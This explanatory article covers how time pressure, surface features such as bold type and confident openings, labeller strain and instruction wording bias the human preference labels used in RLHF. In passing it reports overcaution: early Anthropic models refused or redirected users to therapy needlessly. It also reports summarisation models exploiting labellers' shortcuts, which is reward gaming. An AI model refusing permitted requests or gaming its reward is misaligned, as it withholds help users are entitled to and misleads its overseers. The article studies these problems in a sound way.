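# How annotation conditions and surface features shape human preference labels

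## What is a preference label, and how does training use it?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. That person, paid or volunteer, is called a labeller. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their manner from these labels. Developers fit a second model to many thousands of them so that it can score responses nobody has compared, then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers rely on people's choices because nobody has managed to define a good response in a form that a computer can optimise. Anything that affects those choices, such as haste, the wording of the instructions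 or the look of the text, can therefore affect the finished model.

Suppose a labeller is comparing two responses to the prompt "Is 2100 a leap year?" The first says in one plain sentence that it isn't, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The second opens with "Yes, absolutely!", states in bold that any year divisible by 4 is a leap year, shows the division (2100 ÷ 4 = 525) in a numbered list, and ends by saying that 2100 will have 366 days. The division is right, but the rule is incomplete and the answer is wrong. A labeller who knows the century rule picks the first response in seconds, but one who half remembers the rule as "every four years" has to look it up or choose by tone and formatting.

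### What the labeller records

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, reproduces an early labelling interface from Anthropic. The labeller held a conversation with the model, chose between two possible answers, and could add notes and rate the whole conversation. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. On a five-point scale, the labeller can mark either response as better or much better, or call a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so didn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the scale to a win or loss before training, so most of this detail never reaches the reward model.

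Some projects instead have labellers rate each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and developers then pair a high-rated response with a lower-rated one. Ordinary users also supply labels when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side or when they compare anonymous models on Arena, a public site. Paid labellers follow written instructions, which are often long and full of corner cases. Lambert notes that nobody has studied well how small interface changes affect people's choices.

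A label also shows only that the labeller chose one response over another, and both may be wrong. It doesn't include the labeller's reason unless they leave a note, so a vote for the bold, mistaken leap-year answer looks the same in the data as a vote from someone who checked.

### From label to trained model

InstructGPT's developers first taught a base model to answer questions by showing it roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples. They then trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

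The reward model usually starts as a copy of the question-answering model. Engineers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score. During training the reward model processes both responses of a labelled pair, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that the chosen one scores higher. In the last stage the chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the scores are only a stand-in for what people want, developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

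maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, KL measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training (π) have moved from those of the starting model (π_ref), and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. At this stage, the reward model uses what it learned from the labels to score responses that no person has read or judged. Training the model to raise these scores can amplify a small bias in the reward model.

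Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains the chat model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same labels as reward-model training, so a bias in them passes directly into the chat model.

### The Bradley–Terry model, with a term for style

People do not pick the better response every time, so a reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

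P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

The formula comes from matching players in games. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) asked why it should apply to chat responses, where each response is compared with very few others. Lambert treats it as a useful approximation that often works well, and the argument here relies only on that.

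A single score lumps together everything that attracts a labeller. Splitting it into quality and look gives:

P(A chosen) = σ(Δq + b·Δs)

Δq is how much better A is than B in quality. Δs is 1 if only A has a particular surface feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. A surface feature is a property that is visible without checking the content, such as bold type or a confident opening. The number b is how strongly the feature influences the labeller towards the response that has it.

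Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.2. If two responses are equally good, the labeller chooses the one with the feature σ(0.2), or 55%, of the time. If the response with the feature is worse by 0.2, the two terms cancel and the labeller is equally likely to choose either response. The feature has little effect when the gap in quality is wide. If a response is worse by 2, the labeller chooses it 12% of the time without the feature and 14% of the time with it.

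That last result holds only if the labeller notices the gap in quality. A labeller who checks the leap-year rule sees that the gap is large, and the bold type hardly matters. Without that check, they choose as though Δq were near zero, which is where b has the most influence. The same mild taste for layout can therefore be harmless under one set of annotation conditions (the time allowed, the pay, the instructions, the labeller's expertise) and harmful under another.

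### Noise, bias and why more labels cure only one of them

A labeller who is unaffected by layout will still sometimes pick the worse response by misreading, misclicking or guessing on a close pair. These errors, called noise, go in both directions and average out over many labels. The pull b produces errors in one direction, which is called bias.

For the equally good pair with b = 0.2, 100 labels will typically give the response with the feature an observed win rate within about five percentage points of 55%, which is hard to tell from an even split. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to half a point and the preference for the feature is clear. The reward model then learns this preference, because the scores that best explain such labels have the form r = q + b·s, which is quality plus a bonus of 0.2 for the feature. More labels from the same labellers under the same conditions make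 the estimate of b more precise but do not remove the bonus.

Whether a taste acts as noise or bias also depends on who is in the pool of labellers. If half of them lean towards lists by 0.2 and the other half lean away by the same amount, their votes on pairs of equally good responses average to 50%. If the pool includes only the first half, their votes favour lists. This is one reason the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, is right to describe the preferences behind a reward model as potentially heterogeneous as well as noisy.

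Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and labels from AI models are the reverse. "Low" must mean lower than in AI labels, since his chapter on collecting labels warns that labellers can be swayed by a response's first words, length, formatting and flattery.

### What agreement between labellers can show

Developers often judge label quality by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often labellers choose the same response for the same item. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa account for this chance agreement, so 80% raw agreement becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

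It is easy to misjudge how much labellers would agree by chance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, reports agreement for several features, from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness. It counts a unanimous vote of three labellers as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three labellers choosing between two responses at random would average 75% on that measure, or a little less if some of them declared ties, so the figure for length doesn't show agreement beyond chance.

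Even high agreement does not show that labels track quality, because labellers who share a bias will also agree. Suppose two responses are equally good, but every labeller has a strong bias, b = 2, towards the one with a confident opening. Under the formula, each labeller picks that response 88% of the time, and any two labellers agree on 79% of such pairs. A real quality gap of 2 with no bias from style would produce the same 79%.

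That makes some published agreement figures harder to interpret than they seem. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, compared human and AI labels on 300 prompts, with ties allowed. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and AI models was close to 80% or above, reaching 90.33% in the best case. *TaP* presents this as evidence that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. They may well do so on those pairs, but agreement rates can't show whether either group chose the more accurate response.

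A small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows that high agreement among judges doesn't necessarily mean they chose the better response. It used 30 pairs in which both responses had the same content, one as ordinary prose and the other in markdown, the markup behind headings, bullets and bold type. Human agreement was 0.53, barely above chance, but four of the five AI judges chose markdown almost every time. The sample is small, and markdown may sometimes be easier to read, but better content cannot explain those judges' near-unanimity. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found a similar pattern when AI models classified online replies. On the harder items, the models agreed with one another more than with the human annotations, which random error does not explain.

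### Human labels in current training

Human comparisons were central to the InstructGPT recipe. By 2026, developers also use two cheaper sources. One is the AI label, where a language model makes the choice, often guided by written principles. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI label. The other source is the automatic check, which runs a program against tests or compares a mathematical answer with the known solution. Style does not affect the result of these checks, since bold type does not help code pass a test. Most conversation has no such test, so developers still rely on preferences there.

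For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, NVIDIA trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels, along with some of Arena's human votes and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture, so the same human choices shaped more than one model. The reward model is itself a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before it scores and ranks them.

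The October report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on both kinds of reward at once, with either an automatic checker or a reward model scoring each task. For the larger model, Super, NVIDIA then trained several specialist "teacher" models and distilled them into one. The chat teacher learned mainly through RLHF, on a mixture that included newly collected preference data. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, which concentrated on chat quality and vision. Preferences therefore make up a minority of this training but have most of the influence on how the model talks.

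Some developers collect no new labels. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a stage named RLHF, but its scores come from an existing open reward model, and it uses only the prompts from an older human-labelled dataset, not the labels. Any bias the reward model acquired in its own training carries over into the scores.

It is hard to say how typical this is of the largest commercial models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, with little transparency about the process. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model's developers have released both their full human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

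## How do labellers read two responses, and what does working fast change?

A labeller has to read both responses to notice a difference in quality, but the preference label doesn't show how much the labeller read.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how labellers read, using a labelling page that blurs all the text except what lies under the mouse. The labeller moves the mouse along the lines to read, and its path shows which words they read, in what order and for how long. Psychologists had already used this method in place of eye tracking, which requires special equipment and participants to attend in person, and had found the two about equally sensitive. But those experiments mostly used texts of a sentence or two, so it was less certain that the method would work for chat responses, which are usually longer.

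The PreferRead dataset covers 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the "helpful" portion of the preference data that Anthropic described in 2022. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items. The average item had an 84-word prompt and two responses of about 136 words each. The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs, so every pair got three judgments. Using instructions adapted from Anthropic's, they asked labellers which response was more helpful and told them to read carefully and re-read anything they liked.

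### Labellers skip the ends of responses

Labellers rarely skipped words at the start of a response. They skipped more further in, especially in the response they later rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one. Rejected responses in the dataset were slightly shorter on average (130 words against 142), so length doesn't explain the gap.

De Langis and colleagues call this "cognitive economy", meaning that people often decide partway through and skip the rest. They guess that labellers recognise the weaker response early. That seems plausible, but the mouse path fits another order of events equally well. A labeller could prefer one response for any reason, including its appearance, and then pay less attention to the other. The recording doesn't show whether labellers read less of the losing response because it was worse, or whether it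 lost because they read less of it.

The mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. Not all the remaining words count as missed reading, because even careful readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". Estimating how much content labellers missed would require the same measurement for someone who definitely read everything.

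In 54% of trials, the labeller left a section (the prompt or one of the responses) and later came back to it, counting only visits of a second or more. Labellers came back to the response they chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Of the labellers who re-read anything, 74% looked last at the response they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a last check before submitting, and suggest that people would rather confirm that their chosen response is good than that the other is bad.

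Responses that start well and go wrong near the end are a concern, because labellers may have mostly decided by then and the mistake may have little effect on the label. This is an inference from where labellers skip. PreferRead contains no planted errors, so it can't show how many mistakes they missed.

### Slow readers disagreed more, which doesn't mean that slow reading is worse

The three labellers who judged each pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.25, equivalent to roughly 62% raw agreement if both options are equally common. Their choices matched the original label in Anthropic's data 59% of the time.

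The researchers then compared pairs of labellers who agreed with pairs who disagreed. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315, and moved between sections slightly more often. They were also more likely to loop back and forth between the two responses, which happened in about 18% of trials. Labellers who agreed were more likely to re-read something. Both groups covered about the same share of the words (57% and 58%).

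Labellers set their own pace, and a hard pair both slows them down and divides them, which could explain why quick work appears better. Hard pairs could explain the results for looping in the same way, since looping looks like plain indecision. These results don't show that a labeller who took longer over a given pair would have judged it worse, or that hurrying them would have produced more useful agreement.

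De Langis and colleagues conclude from their word-coverage result that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality. But they measured agreement rather than quality, and two people who skim the same confident opening can easily agree. They also suggest flagging abnormally fast labels as possibly low in quality. That may be a sensible precaution, but their own averages don't support it, since the labellers who agreed were faster.

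When three labellers choose between two options and disagree, they split two to one. Each labeller in the majority then counts once in the agreeing group and once in the disagreeing group. This dilutes the contrast between the groups. The tests also treat these linked observations as independent, so the reported significance is probably somewhat overstated. The difference itself is small, at 23 milliseconds a word, or about 7%.

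PreferRead's largest limitation is that it blurs the page. This slows people down. In a pilot survey with 68 respondents, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking, and seven of those complained, mainly about speed. Blurring also hides much of what a labeller would normally see before starting to read, so a bold phrase halfway down the page can't draw their attention. PreferRead is therefore good evidence about the order and extent of reading, but weak evidence about how layout attracts readers.

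*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) provides a partial check, because it recorded gaze as well as mouse movements. Its readers also gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. With short responses, they reached the end quickly and then reread parts. They also read the left response faster than the right, so position on the screen affects reading, even though PreferRead found no tendency to choose one position over the other. Mouse and gaze were only weakly correlated on short responses, but strongly correlated on longer ones, where people had to move the mouse to scroll. It would therefore be hard to infer reading from ordinary mouse movements on short texts. PreferRead avoids this problem because its blur forces people to move the mouse to read.

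### How much of the label can the first half predict?

If labellers decide early, the opening of a response should predict their choice nearly as well as the whole text. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly, using reward models. They cut every response in existing preference datasets to its first half or less, kept the original labels and trained reward models on the shortened responses. They then measured how often each model gave the better response a higher score on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which the better response is known.

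| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Removing half of every response did little or no harm to the total score, and with the RLHFlow data it helped. At 40%, two datasets scored above their full-text score and two below, and beyond that the scores fell. The totals also combine large changes in opposite directions. With the Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% at the 40% cut, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gain on RLHFlow also came from reasoning. "As good or better" therefore fairly describes several of the totals, but not the results on chat, where style matters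 most.

The pattern held for DPO, which trains the chat model directly on the pairs. A Llama model trained on full Skywork responses won 24.9% of comparisons against a standard baseline, after a correction for length. It won 25.2% when trained on the first half of each response and 21.1% when trained on only the first quarter, slightly less than its 21.5% before this training.

UltraFeedback has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A reward model for truthfulness picked the higher-rated response 85% of the time when given the full text and 81% of the time when given only the first fifth. Much of what earns a high truthfulness rating is evidently predictable from the opening, before most of the claims appear.

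The truncation results don't establish that labellers stop reading at the halfway mark, even when set beside PreferRead. Whoever made the labels had the full responses in front of them, and UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, not people. Qi and colleagues included SHP, the only dataset they present as having both human-written responses and human judgments, to check that the effect wasn't a by-product of machine-written text. The effect persisted there, but human writing has the same redundancy. A response that misunderstands the question in its first sentence will usually go on misunderstanding it, so the opening would predict even a perfectly thorough labeller's choices.

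Cutting responses in half also leaves some surface features in place. Half of a long response is still longer than half of a short one, so a reward model can still use length. The published scores have no margins of error, which matters because the claim rests on differences of a point or less.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a reward model trained on these labels can get most of its accuracy from the first half of a response. Training therefore provides only a weak signal for telling a sound ending from a bad one. Qi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their own success, warning that a model trained this way may improve on benchmarks while moving further from what people value.

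### Haste can cause noise or bias

Labellers can save time by reading less or by settling for less certainty. Settling for less certainty makes their choices less accurate. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off, and the drift-diffusion model is a standard way to describe it. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't come from data on labellers.

Picture a running tally in the labeller's head that starts at zero. Each moment of reading moves it a little. The movement is noisy, but on average it goes towards the better response at a steady rate v, called the drift. If the tally climbs to a threshold a, the labeller picks the better response. If it sinks to −a, they pick the worse one. The threshold is the amount of evidence the labeller wants before deciding, and a person in a hurry settles for less. With the noise set to one unit, the chance of a correct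 choice is:

P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

With a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, a labeller picks the better response 88% of the time and takes 3.0 units of time per decision on average. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces the average time to 0.9 units and accuracy to 73%. The labeller then judges more than three times as many pairs in the same time, but the error rate more than doubles.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with 2av as the gap in quality. Halving the threshold makes every difference in quality look half as large in the labels. The extra mistakes are noise, so a majority vote can average out some of them, but three hasty labellers voting this way reach only 82% accuracy and together take nearly as long as one careful labeller who reaches 88%.

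Now give the worse response a visible cue, such as a confident opening. Suppose the cue shifts the starting point of the tally by 0.5 towards that response, before any real evidence comes in. With a starting point of z = −0.5 the formula becomes:

P(better) = (1 − e^(−2v(a + z))) / (1 − e^(−4va))

| How often the better response wins | Careful (threshold 2) | Hasty (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 88% | 73% |
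| Cue on the worse response | 79% | 46% |

The cue lowers the careful labeller's accuracy by nine percentage points and the hasty labeller's by 27, which leaves the hasty one choosing the worse response more often than the better one. Extra votes compound this bias, so a majority of three hasty labellers chooses the better response only 43% of the time. The cue initially tilts both labellers towards the worse response by the same amount, but it affects the hasty one more because they need less evidence to decide.

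The style term b in the formula is about 0.7 for the careful labeller and about 1.2 for the hasty one. So b isn't necessarily fixed for a given person. Their labels can favour confident openings slightly when they have time and strongly under a deadline, even if their taste hasn't changed.

All of this assumes that the cue acts only at the start. Some cues may keep counting as evidence for as long as the labeller looks at them. A numbered list, for example, might seem thorough on every glance, which would change the drift. Suppose the drift falls from 0.5 to −0.1. The hasty labeller then picks the better response 45% of the time and the careful labeller only 40%, because looking longer adds more of the same misleading impression. Extra time helps against a first impression, but it doesn't correct a lasting misjudgment about what a good response looks like unless the labeller spends the time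 checking something.

The model also greatly simplifies reading by assuming that evidence arrives at a constant rate. A labeller who starts at the top gets the evidence in the order the writer put it. A hurried labeller may read only the opening, and if the error is at the end, the drift up to that point can favour the wrong response.

### What a stopwatch can and can't reveal

Throwing out the fastest labels to remove hurried choices might backfire, because careful labellers also decide quickly when one response is obviously better. In the same model, an obvious difference means a strong drift. With a drift of 2 and a threshold of 2, decisions take 1.0 unit of time on average and are almost never wrong. The hasty labeller on the close pair took 0.9 units and was right 73% of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart by speed alone.

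*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a quick choice may signal a strong preference, and that a reward model would benefit from knowing which preferences are strong. The method sorts each labeller's choices by speed and trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the choice was quick. Comparing each labeller only with themselves removes the effect of some people working faster than others.

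The method worked in simulations, including one in which a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. It matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. But it failed on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 people, with four labels for each pair. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier test, ordinary training scored 52.6%. Training with response times scored 47.2%, about the same as training with the choices ranked in random order (47.7%).

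Preference strength can't be observed directly, so Kaufmann and colleagues used consensus among the four labellers as a proxy. Within a typical labeller's choices, response time and consensus had a correlation of −0.08. Choices were quicker on clearer pairs, as expected, but a correlation that small is close to useless. Response time tracked text length more closely, with a correlation of 0.47. Even that is weaker than one might expect if everyone read everything, and the researchers note that labellers may skim or skip parts of long texts.

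They suspect the design of the task. MultiPref's timing covered choosing a response, stating how strong the preference was, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. Timing only the choice between two responses might show a stronger link with preference strength. So the result counts against using total task time as a measure of preference strength, but leaves open whether decision time would do better.

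When the researchers stopped comparing each labeller's times only with their own and ranked everyone's choices together by time taken, accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs fell below that of the random-order version. They offer two possible explanations but didn't test which was right. Choices between longer texts may have been wrongly counted as weak preferences because the texts take longer to read. Or the people who were always fast may have given poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences.

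In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories and made six judgments on every pair. The typical time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest labeller to 418 for the slowest. The two stories in a pair totalled roughly 1,000 words, so the fastest labeller was reading at more than 500 words a minute, even if the judgments took no time. This labeller kept an even pace throughout and had good reason to be fast, as an English major and professional reader.

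The researchers kept the fast reader's labels, partly because leaving them out moved the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, while leaving out other labellers moved them by as much as 4.1. That is reassuring about the published averages, but it is little evidence that the fast reader judged well. Models with extra training in reasoning won 55.2% of the overall votes. If one of the seven labellers had flipped a coin for all 60 pairs, leaving that person out would have moved this figure by about 0.9 points, which is within the fast reader's range. Agreement among all seven was barely above chance, at 54%, so there was no firm consensus to compare anyone with. The case is a reason not to equate speed with carelessness, but it can't show that speed did no damage.

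### What would settle it

PreferRead, MultiPref and the story ratings all record how long people took, but researchers didn't assign the time at random in any of them, so the effect of haste is mixed with the difficulty of the pair and the habits of the person. Experiments on other kinds of choice have come closer to isolating the effect of time pressure. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 2010 work by Milosavljevic and others, which found that the drift-diffusion model, well established in psychology, could account for the accuracy and timing of value-based choices under both high and low time pressure. Those choices don't involve reading two pages of text, so the finding supports the general argument but not its specific numbers.

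A fairly simple experiment could test this directly on preference labels, using pairs in which one response is known to be better. Half of the labellers would see the cue on the better response and half on the worse one, and each labeller would be randomly given a short or a long time limit. If haste adds only noise, accuracy should drop by a similar amount whichever response has the cue. If haste gives the cue more weight, the accuracy gap between the two versions should widen. In the drift-diffusion example, a careful labeller picks the better response 94% of the time when it has the cue and 79% when its rival does, while a hasty labeller picks it 90% and 46% of the time. Even a small experiment would probably detect a gap that grows from about 14 points to 44. If the gap stayed the same, the only reason for longer time limits would be to reduce noise, and buying more labels might do that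 more cheaply.

### Time limits at work

Paid labellers don't always choose their own pace. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that contract workers who rate the output of Google's AI products had the time allowed for a task cut from 30 minutes to 15. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that some of this work had deadlines as short as three minutes. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its models.

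How tight such limits are depends on the task. At the pace of the PreferRead labellers, reading two responses of 136 words each takes about a minute and a half, so a three-minute limit would leave some time to think. Two responses of 500 words each would take more than five minutes at that pace, though people read faster when they don't have to follow the words with a mouse. Fifteen minutes is plenty for reading but may be very little for checking a dozen medical or legal claims, so a limit like that would cut into checking before it cut into reading.

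If, as Google says, the ratings measure products and don't train them, hurried judgments influence the models indirectly, through decisions about which version looks better. The reports are evidence that some people judge AI output under tight limits, but they don't show that any model picked up a particular habit as a result.

Labellers' shortcuts can end up in the models trained on their judgements. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human comparisons. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the article while skipping irrelevant introductory matter, and labellers rated the results very highly. The researchers cautioned that the models might be exploiting labellers' reliance on simple heuristics. Anyone can quickly confirm that a copied sentence is faithful to the source,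 but judging whether a newly written summary is accurate and covers the right points takes far longer. Those models are small and old by current standards, but responses that a busy labeller can check at a glance still have an advantage over those that take more work to judge.

### Lasting strain is still a hypothesis

Many labellers work under deadlines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that spending weeks with disturbing material, high quotas and little support may also change how people judge, and that a workforce under the same pressures may change in the same direction. They expect strained labellers to favour responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, mostly on prompts about distress, crisis or loneliness.

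Their arithmetic is simple and applies to any shared condition. Let p₀ be the usual chance that a labeller prefers response A, f the share of labels made under the condition, and δ the change it causes. The data will then show:

p = p₀ + f·δ

If a fifth of the labels come from strained labellers, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in A's favour. A reward model that fits the labels exactly would give A a reward bonus of about 0.12. The same calculation works for haste. In the drift-diffusion example where the worse response has the cue, moving a fifth of the labels from careful to hasty labellers lowers the better response's share from 79% to 72%.

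Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If labellers who work together tend to err together, each additional one contributes less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. For estimating an average, these labellers are worth about 48 independent ones. The correlation leaves the size of the bias unchanged but makes any estimate of it much less certain than one from 1,000 independent labellers.

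The two researchers say they invented the numbers for f, δ and the correlation for illustration. They have no direct evidence that preference labellers went through such a change. Their support comes from related work, mainly content moderation and the labelling of harmful material, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain. Some preference labellers may work for the same contractors or see similar material, but public sources don't show how many, or whether it affected their choices. The closest thing to data on tiredness in preference work is the survey that followed the story ratings, in which three of the seven labellers reported fatigue. One of them thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe". The survey came after 60 pairs of stories in a week, which is much less work than months of moderation.

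A company could test the hypothesis if its records include timestamps and an identifier for each labeller. It could look for drift in the labels within a working session, or for sudden shifts across many labellers at once, while controlling for changes in topic, in the model that wrote the responses and in the instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that stable labels under those controls would count against their hypothesis. Their most direct prediction is that labellers' preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, but testing it requires records that only the companies and their contractors have.

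## How do instructions such as "helpful", "harmless" and "clear" change the choice?

Even with unlimited time, a labeller has to know what counts as a better response. Developers partly define this in their instructions, and their definitions have varied, sometimes within a single project. If one labeller is looking for the more helpful response and another for the less harmful one, they can both read the same pair carefully and choose opposite responses, and their labels will look like ordinary disagreement.

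### Anthropic left much of the definition to labellers

The phrase "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) chose the words because they were simple and memorable, but acknowledged that they were ambiguous. They define a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as possible, and asks for any details it needs. An honest assistant gives accurate information, and when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

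A labeller comparing two responses can see whether each is concise, but can't tell from one pair whether the assistant's confidence is justified, because that depends on its record over many answers. Askell and colleagues also wanted the assistant to be honest about its own knowledge. They warned that copying the manner of a humble, honest expert would not be enough, but that manner is mostly what a labeller sees in a single comparison.

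Anthropic gave its labellers much less guidance than these definitions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explained in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not aim to prescribe what the words mean and mostly let labellers interpret them as they saw fit. In the helpfulness task, labellers chose at each turn which of two responses was more "helpful and honest". In a longer set of instructions, Anthropic suggested they ask themselves whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. It added that the answer depends on the request, since someone describing a difficult personal situation may want empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise reply.

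Anthropic told labellers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. Labellers could therefore apply the honesty instruction only to falsehoods they happened to notice.

When a single vote covers two criteria, labellers also can't record that one response is more helpful and the other more honest. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests searching Google. The other is a fluent explanation with mistakes, such as giving 270 as the total number of electors rather than the number a candidate needs to win. The researchers had marked the admission as better, but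 a reward model trained on the labels scored the fluent response much higher. The researchers had written both responses by hand, and the reward model had learned only from text written by models, so the scores may partly reflect unfamiliar material. Someone who wanted help would also understandably vote against "I don't know".

The researchers later compared their own choices with the labellers' on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed on only about 63%, which they called poor, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Some of the disagreement must be noise, and some may come from researchers and labellers having different ideas of what "helpful" means, but the figure doesn't show how much comes from each. The group of labellers whose choices defined the word was also fairly small, with about 20 people at one stage having produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic had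 picked its regular labellers by spot-checking how well they wrote their side of the conversation, not which responses they chose.

### Asking for the more harmful response

Anthropic set a separate red-teaming task for harmlessness, in which labellers deliberately tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. At each turn, they chose the *more* harmful response, and developers then treated the other response as the better one. The first batch of data had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

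The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted strongly. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. It would have scored about 50% if the two qualities were unrelated, so a score well below that means it systematically picked the wrong response. This makes sense, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. The result is good but indirect evidence that the question changes the choice, because the two tasks involved different conversations and no labeller judged the same pair under both questions. Training on a mixture of both kinds of label largely resolved the conflict, especially in larger reward models.

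Asking labellers to pick the worse of two replies, instead of the better one, also affects what a model learns. Their choices show it what to avoid, but they don't steer the conversation towards excellent replies, so the data contains few of them. The simplest way for a model to score well on such data is to write something like "I can't answer that." Some of Anthropic's earlier models became too cautious, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. As a partial fix, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have labellers choose the better response.

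In early versions of the task, labellers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful reply. Some found this confusing and made mistakes. Instructions can therefore bias labels towards one kind of response, and can also add noise if they are hard to follow.

### OpenAI changed the order of priorities

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. Their instructions used nearly the same three criteria but replaced honesty with truthfulness, since nobody can see whether a model believes what it writes. The instructions were also more detailed. "Helpful" included writing in clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. "Truthful" included not inventing details and correcting a false premise in the question. "Harmless"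 included not giving bad real-world advice.

OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation order reflects what they really care about. They didn't use it in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, and because a model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests.

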